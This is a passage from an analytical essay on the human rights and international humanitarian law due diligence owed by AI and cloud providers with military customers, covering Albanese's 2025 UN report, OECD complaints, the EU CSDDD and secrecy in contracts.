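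Withdrawing service can itself hurt people. If one account holds both a ministry's hospital records and its intercepted calls, closing it could endanger patients, so it is better to switch off particular services, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit. An army might also argue that without the provider's model it would use a worse one and hit more civilians. This may be true, but any supplier could make the same argument, so the provider should ask for evidence that its model reduces mistakes.

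Governments can also try to stop a company from withdrawing. Where legal requirements conflict with human rights, companies should respect those rights as far as they can and be able to show how they tried. If the US government had used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply a model without restrictions, the company could have complied and still published its objections and the model's known error rates, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

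### What a war adds

In an armed conflict, companies should carry out heightened due diligence, which means checking more closely and more often how their work affects both people and the conflict. The UN Development Programme's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022) summarises a guide the agency produced with the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. A company assessing a cloud contract might ordinarily check whether the customer respects privacy. Under heightened due diligence, it would also check whether the service prolongs the fighting, inflames a dispute between communities or strengthens one side.

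The guide classifies a company's involvement in harm using three questions from the legal annex to a 2025 report by Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights in the occupied Palestinian territories. Is an actual or potential harm, to people or through the conflict, connected to the company's products or activities? Do those activities increase the risk of that harm? Would they be enough to produce it by themselves? A company is directly linked to the harm if only the first answer is yes, contributes to it if the first two are yes, and causes it if all three are yes.

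The second question makes contribution easy to establish. A ranking tool that lets the same 20 officers consider ten times as many buildings probably increases the risk that they approve a wrong one, even if the tool is as accurate as the analysts it replaced. A provider would reply that better summaries reduce the risk, and only field measurements could settle this. The guide's premise that business activity in a conflict is never neutral also does little to help a company choose its customers. Supplying a country that is defending itself against invasion affects the war too, so a contract's effect on a war is not by itself a reason to refuse it.

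Companies' human rights due diligence also needs to cover IHL. A human rights specialist may regard almost any deliberate killing as a violation, whereas IHL permits attacks on enemy fighters, including some that also kill civilians. IHL also imposes duties that a general human rights review could miss, such as the duty to cancel an attack when new information shows that the target is a clinic. The Lieber Institute's *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL* (2024) argues that the reasoning behind the Guiding Principles extends to IHL because both rest on respect for human life and dignity.

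ICRC's *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024) lists seven good practices for companies:

- a public commitment to respect IHL as well as human rights
- internal rules that put the commitment into effect
- training on the law, including on when staff and property lose protection from attack
- risk analysis that covers armed conflict, for example by mapping where the company's work touches one
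- active steps to promote respect for IHL among partners and suppliers
- reporting on IHL, inside the company and in public
- a process for dealing with violations by or against staff

Most model and cloud companies could adopt the first three within months. The fourth is harder, because a company that sells through integrators may not know which conflicts its product has reached. The ICRC gives the example of a company that combines measures by requiring its security contractors to train in IHL and vetting them for past violations. A provider could do the same with an integrator before licensing a model for military work.

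### The 2025 report on companies and the Palestinian territories

*From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese, 2025) accuses arms makers, banks, universities and technology firms of sustaining Israel's occupation and what she calls a genocide in Gaza. Albanese wrote the report as a Special Rapporteur, an independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints and who does not speak for the UN as a whole. She used more than 200 submissions to build a database of about 1,000 companies and other organisations. She notified more than 45 of the organisations she names, and 18 replied.

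On technology, she writes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon give almost the entire Israeli government access to their cloud and AI services, and that they provided critical capacity when the military's own cloud overloaded in October 2023. She cites an Israeli colonel who in 2024 called cloud technology a weapon in every sense of the word. She finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir supplied predictive-policing technology, military software infrastructure and its AI platform. She also warns that keeping servers in Israel shields companies from accountability. Later reporting supports this warning. A month later, the Guardian revealed that the Israeli unit's recordings were in the Netherlands, and IHRB reports that exposure to European law was one of the things that alarmed Microsoft.

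Albanese applies a much stricter standard than the usual reading of the Guiding Principles. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's presence in the occupied territories is unlawful. Albanese concludes that companies have a prima facie responsibility to avoid or end all dealings connected with the occupation, "totally and unconditionally". She reasons that no amount of leverage can make a contribution to an unlawful occupation acceptable. She also holds that diligence does not excuse a company, because its responsibility depends on its effect on people and what it did to avert the harm.

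The most serious legal objection to Francesca Albanese's 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council is that it moves quickly from responsibility under a voluntary standard to liability, and from the occupation to nearly the whole Israeli economy. The International Court of Justice's 2024 advisory opinion addressed states, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles call for companies to assess each business relationship separately, and a company directly linked to harm should try to use its leverage before it ends the relationship. Albanese describes the economy as a "joint criminal enterprise", but shared trade with Israel does not prove the common criminal plan that this doctrine requires. The court had also not decided whether Israel was committing genocide when the report was published.

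Some of her evidence is too weak to support her conclusions. She treats a remark by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as a sign of executives' knowledge and purpose regarding Israel's unlawful use of force. When accused of killing Palestinians, Karp answered, "mostly terrorists, that's true". He was callous about the others, but he was claiming that most of the dead were lawful targets, so a prosecutor could not treat the remark as an admission. The cloud contracts and the companies' own statements are better evidence, and they support a narrower charge, that the companies supplied an army during a war with many credible reports of violations.

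Israel rejected the report as legally groundless. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, called the UN "transparently antisemitic" on an internal company forum, the Washington Post reported. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Albanese, accusing her of "lawfare" against American and Israeli people. Other UN experts called the sanctions an attack on human rights and the UN system (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UN experts condemn US sanctions on Special Rapporteur Francesca Albanese*). The sanctions did not address any of her factual claims and may discourage other UN experts from naming American companies.

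### Where the standards gain legal force

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has guidelines for multinational companies that include the same due diligence procedure. By 2025, 51 governments had adopted them, including those of the United States and Israel. Each must run a National Contact Point, which takes complaints from trade unions, campaign groups and people affected by a company's conduct. The contact point offers mediation and may publish findings and recommendations, but it cannot fine a company or award damages.

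Two British cases show what a complaint against a technology provider might achieve. In 2021 the UK contact point criticised the digger maker JCB for carrying out no human rights due diligence, although the company knew of claims that Israel used its machines to demolish Palestinian homes. JCB sold the machines through an Israeli dealer, much as a model company might sell through an integrator. In an earlier case, campaigners alleged that Gamma International had supplied spyware to Bahrain. Secrecy prevented the contact point from confirming the sale, but it still criticised the company for having no human rights policy and no due diligence process.

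A complaint about Anthropic or Palantir would normally go to the US contact point, which is part of the State Department and offers mediation without ruling on who is right. The US government would then be running the procedure while also being the company's customer.

European law gives due diligence more force but does not focus on customers. National laws in France, Germany and Norway deal mainly with suppliers. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 will go further, although amendments that entered into force in March 2026 weakened it. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Microsoft, Google and Amazon should easily meet that threshold. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I Package* (2026), member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the directive into national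 law. Companies must comply by July 2029, and fines cannot exceed 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to CDX's *EU Council Adopts Final Omnibus I Package* (2026).

Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) explains that companies must look for harm in their own operations, their subsidiaries, and business partners within their "chain of activities". That chain mostly covers suppliers. It also includes partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company, but not what customers do with the product. A large European integrator would therefore have to consider the working conditions of the people who labelled data for its model supplier, but not the strikes that an army plans on its platform.

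A claimant could still argue that a cloud company's own operations include running the servers on which an army keeps unlawfully intercepted calls. The argument is stronger if the company's engineers built the system for that customer, but no regulator has tested it. Companies are also allowed to concentrate on the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, according to Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*. That would be a reason to examine military contracts if the law covered customers' conduct. The European Coalition for Corporate Justice, a campaign group, blames "relentless corporate lobbying" for the weaker text, in a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ECCJ publishes preliminary legal analysis of 'watered down' CSDDD* (2026).

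Due diligence can also become evidence in an ordinary lawsuit or prosecution. An internal assessment that predicts abuse shows what managers knew, as does a formal warning like the one the Abolitionist Law Center sent to Microsoft in December 2025. Good checks can help a company show that it took every reasonable step, but the commentary on the Principles warns companies not to assume that these checks will absolve them. Companies have conflicting incentives because failing to check counts against them in a negligence case, but in a prosecution for complicity it is worse to have checked and carried on than not to have checked.

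A company's public commitments can also create legal risk. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the mining group Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, partly because Vedanta had published claims about how closely it supervised its subsidiaries. A provider that announces that it monitors military customers for violations of IHL may likewise have to defend that monitoring in court if it misses a violation.

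### Voluntary standards and secret customers

Critics of the Guiding Principles say that companies can ignore them with few consequences. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Starlink about possible complicity in violations in Gaza, and only Palantir replied (*Big tech companies allegedly complicit in war crimes*). Palantir says its due diligence builds principles of IHL and civilian protection into its products, but IHRB writes that the company appears not to have asked the questions IHL requires. Without published assessments, outsiders cannot tell which is right, and Palantir's reply does not show that its checks are better than those of the other companies.

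Defenders of the Principles reply that voluntary standards work through investors, employees and customers, often years before a court could act. Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit's services without a court order, although press coverage and the risk of European data-protection penalties were also major factors. Investor pressure is less dependable against the largest companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in Caterpillar in August 2025 because Israel used the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. That November, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest technology companies.

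The second criticism is that secrecy prevents companies from checking how their products are used. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and Microsoft said it had "no information" about what the Israeli unit was storing. A company's own staff may also withhold information. IHRB reports that some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence, and that staff based in Israel appeared to understand its military purpose. It also reports that the first review cleared the company partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. The head of the Israeli subsidiary has since left, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France. Microsoft has also promised better contract reviews and ways for employees to raise concerns.

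A provider can carry out due diligence even when a customer's operations are secret, because the Principles concern risk as well as particular incidents. It can read UN inquiries, casualty records and press reports about the customer, test its model on realistic military tasks, and refuse contract terms that would prevent it from suspending service. It could also ask for an independent reviewer with a security clearance to examine the logs and tell the company only whether serious problems exist. The Pentagon objected when Anthropic offered to approve exceptions by telephone, but a review after the event would not delay an operation. If a customer refuses even that, the provider has almost no leverage, which under the Principles is a reason to consider ending the relationship.
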